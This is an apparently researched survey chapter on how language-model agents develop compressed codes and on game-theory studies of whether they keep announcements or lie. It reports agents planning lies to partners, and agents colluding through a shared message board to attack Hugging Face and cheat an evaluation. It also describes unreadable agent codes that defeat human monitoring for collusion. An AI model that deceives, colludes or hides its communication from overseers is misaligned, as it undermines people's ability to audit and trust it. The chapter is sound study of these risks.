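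### From a sentence to five characters

In Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin mention two of the tasks. In "Spot the Differences", agents exchange messages to find out how pictures differ. The other task concerns a Veyru, an imaginary cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger who is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine has to report the symptoms by phone to an expert doctor, who can't observe the patient. The stranger then has to carry out the doctor's instructions and report how the Veyru responds. If the two take too long to communicate, the patient gets worse.

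The agents start in plain English and repeat the task over many rounds. In one experiment, according to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an instruction that began as a full English sentence had shrunk several rounds later to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

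An invented example shows how a message could shrink this far. Suppose the doctor first writes "Shine a blue light on the top side for ten seconds." The two agents then notice that only the colour, side and duration ever change, and agree to send just "blue top ten". Later they cut each word to one character and send "bT1". If they then swap these characters for arbitrary ones, the message might be "k4x". Someone who knows the task could probably guess what "bT1" means, but not "k4x".

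Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found three conditions essential for new codes to develop. The agents had to be under pressure to communicate efficiently, run on strong models, and have a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. The postmortem probably matters because a doctor who suddenly sends "k4x" to a partner that has never seen it will waste time or harm the patient. If the agents hold their postmortems in English, the record may also be the best dictionary of the code that a human investigator could get.

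*From Signals to Structure* (2026) gives another reason why a pause for reflection could help. In its experiments, pairs of language models had to negotiate a code, and their success depended on whether they could consolidate what they had learned. As the number of possible codes grew, the agents' window of recent rounds contained less evidence about each one, and coordination failed whatever the size of the window. An agent that writes down a rule after a round doesn't have to work it out again from a few old examples.

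### Passing a code to new agents

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new agents picked up a team's code from seeing it in use, and took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that could not have invented a code could still learn one. The vision-language models that read transcripts of the tangram game similarly learned a human pair's private names from earlier turns.

A mixed team may therefore need only a few strong models to start a code that all its members later use. If an operator replaced the strong models with weaker ones, the team might not return to English, because the newcomers could learn the code from existing messages.

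Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation learns from earlier ones and builds on their work. They write that only humans had shown this before. The process requires agents to improve a code over many generations as well as learn it from others, but a code can also get worse as agents pass it on. *Searching for Structure* (2024) had language models learn and use artificial languages that began without any structure. Passing a language from one generation of models to the next made it easier to learn, but could also leave a degenerate vocabulary, in which different meanings share a word. Sharing words in this way can make a language easier to learn, but it also makes the language less useful to the doctor.

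### New language or shortened English?

People who write "brb" for "be right back" are still using English, since anyone who knows the abbreviation can restore the original words in order. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues think their agents did more than abbreviate English. They describe the agents' codes as compositional (built from meaningful parts) and morphologically productive, meaning that agents can form new words from existing pieces by a regular pattern, as English speakers do with "un-" and "-able".

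Suppose the doctor in the invented example can choose among six sides, five colours and four durations, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible instructions. Agents that gave each instruction its own code would have to learn 120 codes, but with a compositional system they would need to learn only 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 parts. A newcomer who had learned those parts could follow an instruction that nobody had sent before. The language-model pairs in *From Signals to Structure* usually settled on a lookup table instead, with a separate code for each whole message.

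Compositionality alone doesn't show that a code is a new language, because "bT1" is compositional but is plainly shortened English. Being unreadable to people doesn't show it either, since most people can't read a stenographer's notes of an English speech. Researchers could get better evidence by giving the messages to new readers, either people or fresh copies of the model, who knew the task but had never seen the code in use. If these readers understood most messages at once, the code would still depend on English. If they didn't, researchers could give them a glossary of the parts. If they could then translate word by word, the code would be English with new spellings. If they also had to learn new rules for combining the parts, the code would have a new grammar. Researchers could also start some teams in Japanese and check whether the finished codes kept traces of the starting language.

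Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. Two models played a reference game with ten pictures, and in one condition the researchers told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for them. When the pictures were flags and the descriptions were about ten characters long, pairs using the invented language succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of similar length. The invented language also did better for everyday photographs but had no consistent advantage for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

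When the receiver did not know the sender was using a special language, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and by 30 to 40 for the simple shapes. Random guessing would succeed only 10% of the time, so uninformed receivers still understood many of the flag descriptions. Much of that language was probably shortened English, or at least something another copy of GPT-4o could guess more easily than a person could.

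Without any instruction to invent a language, most models made up words in large numbers only when the researchers asked for a one-word description. For flags, the results were:

| Model | New words among one-word descriptions | Flags identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 46% | 78% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 22% | 67% |
| **Qwen2-VL** | 0% | 70% |
| **Pixtral** | 75% | 9% |

Pixtral invented the most words but did no better than guessing, and Qwen2-VL did well with existing words, so a new word doesn't prove that anything has been communicated. GPT-4o's "Surfdog", for a photograph, joins two English words, while "blorple", for a flag, has no obvious English source. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models could make their messages hard for outsiders to interpret when told to.

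### Emergence World

In September 2026 the New York company Emergence reported that its agents had developed unfamiliar ways of talking, even though no task penalised long messages. The agents live in Emergence World, a simulated town where they hold roles, vote, spend money and use more than 120 tools for weeks at a time. *Emergence World* (2026) describes the platform and its first run, and presents the town as an open-ended environment where scoring individual tasks is not enough.

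The language findings come from the second run, which lasted 16 days and put ten agents in each of eight worlds. Seven worlds each ran on a single model and one had a mixture. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, lists several phrases that spread among the agents:

| Phrase | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| **"ledger remembers"** | What you do is on record and may count against you | nearly 5,000 |
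| **"cold read"** | A check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 |
| **"name-first"** | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| **"clean null"** | A confirmed absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

Most of these phrases are about whether to believe somebody. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) suggests that this is because the second run had a reputation system, which gave agents a standing they could lose. But attaching a name to a claim makes it more believable only if others check claims and remember who made them.

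Within days, the researchers could not understand about 55% of messages in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and more than 40% in the Claude world. The figure reached 20% for DeepSeek and stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral almost throughout. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day. Agents can coin phrases without becoming unreadable, since SmarterArticles attributes "the ledger remembers" to an agent running on a Mistral model.

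Some news outlets made these results sound almost like a conspiracy. In the headline of Fernández de Lis's article, the agents invent a language "to shut humans out", and Euronews published *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) described familiar words used in unfamiliar ways, which was closer to the evidence.

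SmarterArticles compares the coverage to a story from 2017, when Facebook researchers trained two programs to negotiate without rewarding them for keeping to grammatical English. The programs drifted into repetitive strings, and the researchers changed the training. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down, in a panic, an AI that had invented a secret language. SmarterArticles argues that the Emergence agents' messages are compressed, and that readers can recover their meaning. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which is clear enough to anyone who knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers. But even the researchers could not decode some messages, such as "mouthless action-change".

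Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, also rejects the dramatic reading. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that Emergence has not shown that its agents invented an entirely new language or hid anything on purpose. In this account, some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. An unreadable message may therefore contain very little information. Researchers could test this by swapping phrases at random, as Lowe and colleagues did with the messages of trained agents.

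Emergence ran each world only once, so the differences between models may be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain the collapse of the Grok world, because *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a world run by Grok also lost all ten of its agents within four days in the first run. Outsiders could not easily check the language findings, because when SmarterArticles published its criticism, Emergence had released the agents' profiles and the town's rules but not the full transcripts.

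GlossoGen gives stronger evidence of a change of language than Emergence World, because researchers could repeat the task and vary the conditions. In Emergence World, familiar words could take on local meanings even though no task was designed to shorten messages. Its agents still had some reason to be brief, because a short phrase saved them from explaining the same idea again.

### What people lose

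Schmidt Sciences lists three things people can no longer do when they can't read agents' messages. They can't monitor the agents for cheating or collusion. They can't trace how a team reached its answer, so if the Veyru died, nobody could tell whether the stranger had misreported a symptom or the doctor had ordered the wrong treatment. And they can't take over from an agent partway through a task, because they wouldn't understand anything said so far.

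Developers nevertheless have a reason to encourage short codes. Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and each one takes computing time. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) presents a method that saves tokens by having models reason in compact symbols. The paper acknowledges that this could make auditing harder and proposes that a smaller model write a readable explanation at the end. This explanation would help a user, but it could leave out or misstate part of the reasoning, so an auditor would still need to understand the symbols.

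A model might also translate the code while the agents are working. Weaker models learned GlossoGen's codes from use, so a model that the overseers trust could perhaps learn a code from the message record. But a translation is harder to test than an action based on the code. People can check whether the stranger gives the Veyru the right treatment, but if they can't read the original, they have no direct way to tell whether an English translation is complete.

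Readable messages do not guarantee good behaviour. Baronchelli describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, into agents that found a shared message board during OpenAI evaluations. The agents used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to divide up work and shared resources. When some agents impersonated others, a few began to sign their messages cryptographically, which made the sender much harder to fake. These conventions helped the agents organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the hope of cheating an evaluation. Investigators found that some agents had recognised the attack as wrong and outside their task, but had joined because helping the group seemed useful. This would have been much harder to discover if the agents had written only in strings like "@D8fB".

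## Announcement games: whether models keep their promises

A message in plain English can still be false. The most direct way to study this is to have agents announce what they will do, let them choose in private, and compare their choices with their announcements. How much a mismatch matters depends partly on whether anyone had a reason to believe the announcement.

### When a free promise deserves belief

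In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a hunter who goes after hare gets the same meal whatever the other hunter does. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed a version in which this is no longer true (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other hunts | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Play safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting is the best reply to a partner who hunts, because it earns 9 rather than 8, but it earns nothing if the partner plays safe. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 9p on average and playing safe earns 8p + 7(1 − p). Hunting is therefore better only if p is above 7/8, so a promise to hunt would have to be very convincing.

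A player who has already decided to play safe earns 8 if its partner hunts and 7 if its partner plays safe, so it also wants the partner to hunt. It will say "I will hunt" just as a sincere hunter would, so the promise is weak evidence that the player will hunt.

In their 1996 article *Cheap Talk*, the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin gave two tests for an announcement of this kind. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

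| Announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| **"I will cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma** | No | No |
| **"I will hunt" in Aumann's game** | Yes | No |
| **"I will hunt" when hare always pays the same** | Yes | Nearly: a hare hunter gains nothing by lying |
| **"I will pull the third lever" in the lever game** | Yes | Yes |

In Aumann's game, the credibility of a promise to hunt depends on when the speaker chooses its move. A speaker who is still undecided, and expects its partner to believe the promise, has a good reason to hunt. If the speaker had already decided to play safe, it makes the promise only to get its partner to hunt. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would still help the two players hunt.

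### Six games with assigned announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on six games:

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0 and the others 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5 |
| **Diner's Dilemma** | Cheap or expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, and all split the bill equally |
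| **El Farol Bar** | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying pays 0 |
| **Fishing** | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but if the total exceeds three fish per player, the lake collapses and all get 0 |
| **Public Goods** | Give 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and all share it equally; players keep what they did not give |
| **Weakest Link** | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own effort |

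In each prompt, the researchers explained the rules, told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked for its actual choice with brief reasoning. The other players existed only as numbers in the prompt. The researchers instructed the model to maximise its own payout. They went through the possible announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each question five times, and recorded the most common answer.

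They call every departure from an announcement a lie, and sort lies into four kinds by what would happen if everybody else did as announced. In the table, the third column gives each kind's share of all choices, and the last column gives its frequency in the cases where it was possible:

| Kind | Effect on the agent and the group | Share of all choices | Frequency where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
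| **Win-win** | Agent gains, group no worse off | 29% | 73% |
| **Selfish** | Agent gains, group loses | 16% | 38% |
| **Altruistic** | Agent doesn't gain, group does | 3% | 28% |
| **Sabotaging** | Neither gains | 9% | 19% |

In Weakest Link, for example, an agent that announced an effort of 5 when another agent announced 2 can make a win-win deviation by dropping to 2, which saves it 6 points without hurting the group. In a three-player Public Goods game, an agent gets back only half a token for each token it gives, so every profitable deviation is selfish, because keeping a token always benefits the agent and hurts the group.

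On average, the models deviated in 56.6% of cases. Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind each of 20,428 deviations and score how far it showed awareness of breaking an announcement. The last column below combines the two lowest scores, for reasoning that never mentioned the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any change:

| Model | Cases in which it deviated | Deviations it did not acknowledge |
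|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 68% | 42% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 67% | 85% |
| **GPT-5** | 64% | 47% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 59% | 47% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 57% | 29% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 57% | 21% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 56% | 89% |
| **DeepSeek-v3.2** | 54% | 56% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 29% | 70% |

The average deviation rate of 56.6% is lower than the 66.7% expected from a model whose choices were unrelated to its announcements. Such a model would deviate half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini deviated exactly 66.7% of the time. Most of the other models deviated less often, so their announcements seem to have had some influence on their choices.

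Qwen3-30B stuck to its announcement in every Public Goods case, while GPT-5 and three other models deviated in about 83% of them. But in Weakest Link, Qwen3-30B also stuck to its announcement when this helped nobody, missing more than 90% of its chances for a win-win deviation. Group size made almost no difference to the average.

### Whether these were broken promises

A promise binds the person who made it, partly because others rely on it. In this study, Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements, the prompt did not describe them as promises, and no other agent was there to rely on them. They assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities, and they argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own as well. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can announce the action it would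 take anyway.

Breaking some of the assigned announcements was also better for everyone. In the paper's example, three fishers share a lake that can sustain a catch of nine fish. The model "announced" two fish and the others four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and every player is better off, yet this counts as a lie. About half of all deviations were win-win.

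The win-win label can also make a deviation look safer than it is, because the label is based on the others keeping their word. Suppose the three fishers announce two fish each. Any one of them could take five, which would bring the total to nine and harm nobody. If all three reason this way, they take fifteen and destroy the lake.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models broke their promises without showing any awareness of it, but unacknowledged deviations were the majority for only four of the nine models. Across all models, 54% of deviations went unacknowledged. In another 30%, the model acknowledged the change in its reasoning, but in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". Only about 5% received the awareness score for openly using words like "lie" or "betray", and 12% received the highest score, for strategic awareness.

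A model asked for brief reasoning may also leave out something it noticed, especially when the prompt has just stated it. The highest score doesn't always indicate deceit. In one answer that received it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "announced" two fish but took none because it feared that the others would catch more than they said. In another, the model invented a motive for an announcement the researchers had written, explaining that it had announced zero fish "to encourage others to catch more".

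Breaking a promise is different from deceiving somebody. A speaker can make a sincere promise, then change its mind and break it. It can also deceive by announcing something it doesn't intend to do, and then do it after all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the speaker intended when it spoke, and they can't learn that from an assigned announcement.

### Lies planned in advance

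In the same group's next study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then took turns making public announcements, and each could read the earlier ones before choosing its action in private. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings were included in the next round's prompt. The rules set no penalty for breaking an announcement.

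The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches in which the announcement already differed from the private plan:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
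| **Fishing** | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| **Public Goods** | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Weakest Link** | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all eighteen combinations, agents broke about half of their announcements and had planned about four in five of these breaches. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the main exception. Its agents usually announced the action they planned and then took a different one. In another 18% of GPT-5.2's choices in this game, the agent had planned to break its announcement but kept it.

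The differences between games partly fit Farrell and Rabin's tests. Weakest Link is a Stag Hunt for many players. An agent that plans to make no effort earns 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by promising effort. Claude kept its word in all 1,000 choices in this game, and every agent made the full effort. In the Diner's Dilemma, a promise to order the cheap dish fails both tests, because the expensive dish is better for the speaker whatever the others order, and the speaker wants the others to order the cheap one. All of Claude's agents broke their announcements in the first round of that game.

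The contrast in Weakest Link also shows that a model's behaviour after assigned announcements is a poor guide to its behaviour after announcements it chooses itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from half of its assigned announcements in that game, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 kept all of its own from the first round. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 departed from half of its assigned announcements and GPT-5.2 departed from nearly all of its own. The comparison is rough because these are different models in different conditions, but models kept their own announcements more often than assigned ones in Weakest Link and less often in the Diner's Dilemma.

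Breaking an announcement did not always do harm. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and each earned 2.99 per round. GPT-5.2's agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. Although the Llama agents were all cooperating, they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible.

Greater honesty did not always mean more cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents kept ordering the expensive dish, but after the first round they mostly stopped hiding it and broke between 6% and 28% of their announcements. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. GPT-5.2's agents ended up giving almost nothing and saying so, while Claude's gave more as the game went on. Llama, however, broke between 83% and 91% of its announcements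 in every round of Public Goods, and GPT-5.2 broke more of its announcements as the Volunteer's Dilemma went on.

Shi and colleagues also had different models dine together. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The researchers think Llama took announcements as commitments while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as cheap talk. The evidence for this is mixed, since the Llama agent's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, but the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Because all diners pay the same share of the bill, the gap in earnings shows only that Llama ordered the cheap dish more often than its partners did, not whether it did so because it believed their announcements.

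This study removes the objection that the researchers chose the words, and the private plans make it possible to distinguish planned deceit from a change of mind. However, the planning prompt had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. Later prompts also included the agent's plan, so a model that had written "announce cheap, order expensive" only had to follow that plan. The prompts can't have forced the models to lie, since Claude never lied in Weakest Link under the same instructions, but they may have raised the share of lies that the models planned. The models also wrote the plans on request, and the plans may not reflect what led to their choices.

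### False reports of a choice already made

In *When Agents Lie*, agents could still revise their private plans. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) instead had each of 18 models secretly choose A or B before writing a message to its partner in its own words. The partner then chose. Because the model had already made its choice, a message naming the other option could not have resulted from a change of mind. The prompt asked the model to earn as many points as possible and didn't mention deception.

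The main game was Matching Pennies, in which the model earned 20 points if both players chose the same letter and the partner earned 20 if they chose different ones. The researchers compared it with four other conditions and ran 144 trials of each for every model:

| Compared with | Why lying should be rarer there | Models that lied significantly less there |
|---|---|---|
| **A game in which every payoff is 0** | There is nothing to win | 11 of 18 |
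| **Matching Pennies after the partner has chosen** | The message comes too late to matter | 11 of 18 |
| **A Stag Hunt** | Both players can get their best result together | 4 of 18 |
| **Matching Pennies with a reminder that lying is morally wrong** | The prompt discourages it | 8 of 18 |

All 18 models misreported their choice at least sometimes, but even the highest rates in Matching Pennies were only about 50%. A skilled liar would aim for that rate, because a partner who knew that the messages were usually false could reverse them. A model that picked its message at random would also misreport about half the time. The second comparison helps to separate these explanations, since random errors should be just as common when the partner has already chosen, but for eleven models the misreporting rate differed.

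Models that did better on two separate reasoning tests also tended to adjust their lying more to the situation. The correlations that Taylor and Bergen report as significant range from 0.53 to 0.59. In two pairs of closely related models, the version trained to reason at length misreported far more often in Matching Pennies than the ordinary version. That training may have taught the models when lying helps, but the versions could differ in other ways, such as how well they follow an instruction to win points.

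Taylor and Bergen define deception by its function, as researchers in animal behaviour do. A message is deceptive if it is false and the sender would benefit if a trusting receiver acted on it. By this definition, the models deceived without being asked to, but the results do not show a breach of trust, because a sensible partner would not believe the message. In Matching Pennies, a sender who tells the truth to a trusting partner is sure to lose, so it wants to be believed only when its message is false. This is the reverse of self-signalling, and such a lie is closer to a bluff at cards than to a broken agreement. One model, Llama 3 70B, misreported its choice less often when told that its partner could also see the payoffs.

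Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, found false messages in a more complex competitive setting. Their agents managed industry, armies and a shared environment, and could announce whom they would attack next. The agents misled each other even without permission to lie. Explicit permission increased bluffs and diversions more than direct betrayal.

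These studies answer the objection that the models had not chosen their words, and they show that models sometimes knowingly say something false. They provide less evidence that models betray partners who have good reason to trust them. The closest case is Taylor and Bergen's Stag Hunt. In 244 of about 2,600 trials, a model took the safe option and then told its partner that it had chosen the risky one, which is rewarded only if both choose it. The opposite mismatch occurred 66 times, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Aumann's explanation doesn't fit either, because the safe option in this version appears to give the same payoff whatever the partner does. The model therefore had nothing to gain from the lie, though a partner who believed it would have received no payoff.

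## Free messages in repeated games

The announcement studies mostly measured what senders do with free messages. A message can also change how its receiver behaves, especially when the same agents meet repeatedly. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites experiments in which group discussion among people sharply reduced defection, largely because they committed to cooperate and then did so. Three studies from late 2026 tested the effects of free messages between language models.

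### Steadier play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired copies of four small open models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each agent chose between A and B for ten rounds, without knowing when the game would end. In half of the roughly 19,200 games, the agents exchanged one short sentence each before either chose.

The pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two other games. In Snowdrift, each player would rather leave a chore to the other, but the worst outcome is that nobody does it. In Harmony, A pays more whatever the other player does. The prompts presented each game in six ways, for example as business competition, friendship or diplomacy. The table gives a player's points for each pair of choices, with its own choice first, and the results without and with messages:

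| Game | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Rounds in which both chose A | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 42% → 72% | 2.34 → 2.74 |
| **Snowdrift** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 48% → 75% | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 56% → 83% | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| **Harmony** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 58% → 83% | 3.40 → 4.43 |

The main measure was how often an agent switched to the other action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. An agent that drew its action at random each round would switch at most half the time, so 63.8% means that some agents were systematically alternating. Two of the models did this almost constantly when they could not talk:

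| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5** | 94% | 11% |
| **Granite 3.3** | 92% | 18% |
| **Falcon 3** | 37% | 29% |
| **Gemma 2** | 32% | 17% |

Qwen and Granite account for about 87% of the average fall. For the other two models together, switching fell from about 34% to 23%.

The alternation made no strategic sense. In Harmony, both silent Qwen agents switched after every round in 591 of 600 games, and in most of these they moved together, from both choosing A to both choosing B and back. That earns 5 and 0 points in turn, while staying with A would earn 5 every time. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating the letter they wrote last. An earlier paper, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), found that silent Qwen and Granite agents remained unstable in the Prisoner's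 Dilemma even when the researchers turned off randomness in the models' choices, so chance variation isn't the cause.

If the models were avoiding repetition, almost any text between one letter and the next might have stopped them from doing so. A condition in which agents exchanged irrelevant sentences for ten rounds would have tested this, but the experiment did not include one. Also, only the prompt for the games with messages contained a long passage about using messages strategically.

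The rise in joint cooperation is also hard to interpret because A was the better joint choice in every game and the prompts always listed it first. Models in the naming game often favoured a name because of its letter or its position in the list. An agent that stopped alternating and settled on A for either reason would look cooperative. Lorè and colleagues did not swap the labels to check for this.

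The messages probably did not work as commitments do among people, because the prompt told agents not to "discuss or disclose" their actions. Compared with play without messages, they significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and presentation and increased it in five. All five presented the game as a friendship or as work in a team.

### Testing the words and their source

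To find out what in a message mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from games with messages and changed only the text shown just before the choice. They measured the model's probability of choosing A in successive rounds and calculated how likely its choices were to differ. If the probability is 0.9 in both rounds, the chance of a switch is 0.18. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance is 0.82. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with showing no message. Negative numbers mean more switching:

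| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner's message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **The agent's own message, presented as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| **The partner's message, presented as the agent's own** | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| **Irrelevant facts, presented as unrelated text** | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| **Irrelevant facts, presented as the partner's message** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

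The irrelevant text, which began "The sky is blue. Grass is green", made all four models less steady when it seemed to come from the partner. For Qwen, a relevant message from the partner had the largest steadying effect, but the agent's own words had just as large an effect when they were attributed to the partner. Qwen was therefore responding to a plausible message attributed to its partner, whether or not the partner had written it.

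In the replays, the latest message made almost no difference to Granite, although messages had cut its switching by more than 70 points in live play. The replays used histories from games with messages, where play was already fairly steady, so they could have missed an effect that built up over earlier rounds.

The same message could also have opposite effects depending on the partner's last move. In another set of replays, the researchers varied that move and paired it with either a friendly message about seeking mutual benefit or a selfish one about maximising the partner's own score. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after the partner had chosen A, but lowered it by 24 points after B. Granite showed a similar reversal. This is probably because both models became more likely to switch when the partner's message did not fit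 its last move.

Lastly, the researchers intervened inside Qwen and Falcon during the Prisoner's Dilemma. A neural network processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers took the average difference between the lists produced by friendly and selfish messages, and removed that component from an agent's state whenever it chose an action. Doing so at layer 22 of 28 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%, and doing so at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen alternated with high confidence, as it had when silent, rather than choosing at random.

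This shows that steady play depends on the component, but not that the component represents what the partner said. The two messages favour different actions, so the component may only reflect a preference for A over B. Lorè and colleagues also did not remove a random component of the same kind in live play, so any damage at those layers could have this effect.

### Messages made only of numbers

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3 play versions of the same four games, either once or for ten rounds. The prompt made each agent cooperative or selfish. In the main condition, each message had to consist of ten numbers instead of words, and the numbers had no preassigned meaning.

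The agents mostly sent numbers from the payoff table. In single-round games with ordinary decimal numbers, the five most common ones made up 65% to 100% of what a model sent. When a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent played Snowdrift, the most common exchange was ten 3s answered by ten 5s. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who leaves the work to the other gets 5.

This apparent statement of intent was unreliable. In the Stag Hunt, the equivalent exchange, ten 4s answered by ten 3s, occurred in 18 of 50 games. The agent that sent the 4s then cooperated in nine of those games and defected in the other nine. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Its partner continued the sequence correctly and then defected.

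To test whether receivers responded, the researchers checked whether an agent's action was statistically related to the most common number in the message it received. They did this separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. About 5% of these tests should find a relationship by chance:

| Source of the numbers | Single-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
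| **Agents told to send a message** | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| **Agents asked for random numbers** | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| **A random number generator** | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

In single-round games, actions were related to the numbers about as often when the sender was only trying to produce random numbers as when it was not, so those numbers are closer to cues than to signals.

Buscemi and colleagues argue that the received message must have influenced the action in single-round games, because nothing else the receiver saw varied between runs. But each agent also saw its own message, and the second agent wrote its message after reading the first agent's. If the first agent's action matched its own message and the second agent's reply echoed that message, the action would be related to the reply even if the first agent had ignored it. Randomly generated numbers would have no such relationship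 to the first agent's message, so echoing could explain part of the contrast. Swapping messages just before the choice, as Lowe and colleagues did with trained agents, would be a better test.

The researchers found no shared code, and the effect on cooperation differed between models. Selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 2% of the time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma when they could write English, and 53% when they could send only decimal numbers. Selfish GPT-4o agents never cooperated without messages but cooperated 14% of the time with English. In the last round of the ten-round version, selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 18% of the time with English and 96% with numbers. Agents in that version had little reason to build trust, since they knew which round was last and only that round's penalty counted.

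Simply seeing random numbers could also change the agents' behaviour. Two cooperative Mistral agents normally cooperated about 95% of the time in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 59% of the time when they saw output from the random number generator. Their choices did not depend on which numbers they saw.

### Deceivers in pairs and groups

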